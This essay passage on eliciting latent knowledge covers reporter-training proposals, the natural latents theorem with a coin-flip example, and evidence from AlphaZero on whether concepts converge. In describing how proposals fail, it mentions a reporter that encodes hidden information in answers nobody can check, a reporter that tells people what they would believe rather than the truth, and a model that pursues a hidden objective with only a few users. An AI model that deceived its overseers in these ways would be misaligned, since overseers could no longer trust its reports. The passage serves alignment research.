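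The read-out clause would exclude this counterexample, because a linear score with moderate weights can't change much when the activations barely change. But if human belief is also linear, its score is just as smooth, and the penalty no longer favours the truth. Proposals to select reporters that depend on fewer activations have the same problem, because the proof would make the direct translator as simple as a single weighted sum, and the human simulator would be equally simple.

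Another approach rewards a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to reconstruct the network's internal state. True answers should be more informative than answers that report what a viewer would believe. However, the reporter could use its answers as a code. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of questions about the far side of the moon. Nobody could check the answers, so the reporter could vary them to pass on unrelated information.

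A prize-winning idea by Abram Demski fits the guarantee better. Researchers change the network's state just enough to change the reporter's answer, rerun the later computation, and see what else changes. With the use clause, they could do this by moving the activations along the direction a probe has found. If that direction represents truth, the predicted weight on the diamond's stand should change, rather than the predicted entry in a guard's logbook, which should change if the direction represents belief. This test needs no label for the difficult case, but it needs a consequence that people know depends on the diamond itself, which becomes harder to find as plans become harder to follow.

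### When one agent's concept translates into another's

The direct translator presupposes that a human concept such as "the diamond is there" is some function of the network's own concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure of such a translation. Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable of their own, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob. A natural latent is a hidden variable that meets two conditions:

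$$\text{mediation:}\quad P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \text{redundancy:}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Mediation means that once you know $\Lambda$, neither part gives further information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can find the temperature by measuring any sizeable region, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one region barely helps you predict the motion in a distant one.

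The theorem assumes that Bob's variable satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it must then be a function of Bob's. This is because once $\Lambda_B$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both always equal $\Lambda_A$, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So $\Lambda_A$ has a single value for each value of $\Lambda_B$.

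This argument needs Alice's variable to satisfy only the redundancy condition, and that condition is necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of $X_1$ to be a function of his. He could also use $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell assume from the start that her variable also satisfies mediation, because each agent's variable is meant to explain the connection between the two parts.

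The result also tolerates small errors. Let $H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's variable once Bob's is known. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}} ,$$

where the two terms on the right measure how far mediation and redundancy fail. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias could equally well be any number between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Let $\Lambda_B$ be the bias and $\Lambda_A$ the median of the first batch, which records whether most of the flips were heads.

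Given the bias, the batches are independent, so $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. The two batches nearly always have the same median. The exception is when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. The median is then roughly a coin toss, with up to 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact calculation gives $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}=0.058$ bits. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose.

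The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Knowing that most flips were heads doesn't tell you whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, and that difference would show in both batches. The example therefore illustrates how one variable determines another, but not a full translation between them. If both were natural latents, each would determine the other.

This theorem would complement the guarantee, because it identifies concepts that two agents can translate, whatever words they use. It doesn't require the translation to be linear or even easy to compute, but the guarantee would make it both if the concept were in $\mathcal{C}$. Neither result matches words to variables, which Wentworth and Lorell leave to the agents.

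A natural latent also may not exist, and several safety concepts look like poor candidates. If a model pursues a hidden objective only with a few users, most conversations contain no evidence of it, so redundancy fails. In the vault, suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the videos from two cameras and that a thief can fool both. We can then tell from either video whether the cameras show a diamond, but not whether one is there. The translatable concept would be the appearance of a diamond, which is what the human simulator reports.

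The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions, and this is least likely to hold where a model's knowledge is most superhuman. The requirement applies only to the chosen observables, so a person and a model could disagree about everything else. But the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in 39 of the 52 puzzles they tried before studying its solutions, which suggests that they and the program expected different moves to work.

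### Shared data or a shared world

Wentworth and Lorell start by observing that concepts seem to converge. People understand each other, neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, and researchers can often merge separately trained networks. A sceptic can object that today's language models all learned from much the same human text. If that is why models agree with us, their agreement gives no reason to expect familiar directions for anything the text leaves out.

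AlphaZero is the best counterexample to this objection, because it had no human games to copy. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts could still be predicted accurately from its activations, and that a method that did not start from human concepts also found factors people could interpret. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that babies must already have most of a concept before they learn the word for it, because they need only a handful of examples.

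These replies show that copying isn't the only cause of convergence, but they don't take us far beyond human concepts. Babies have the same kind of brain as the people who teach them, and AlphaZero plays chess by the same rules as its human opponents, so any strong player needs some notion of winning material. A study that starts with a list of human concepts can measure only how much of that list a network has learned. When Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero without such a list, they found directions that human games hardly use. A better test of the sceptic's objection would start from concepts in a network trained on data that people didn't write, such as weather measurements, and look for them in a language model.
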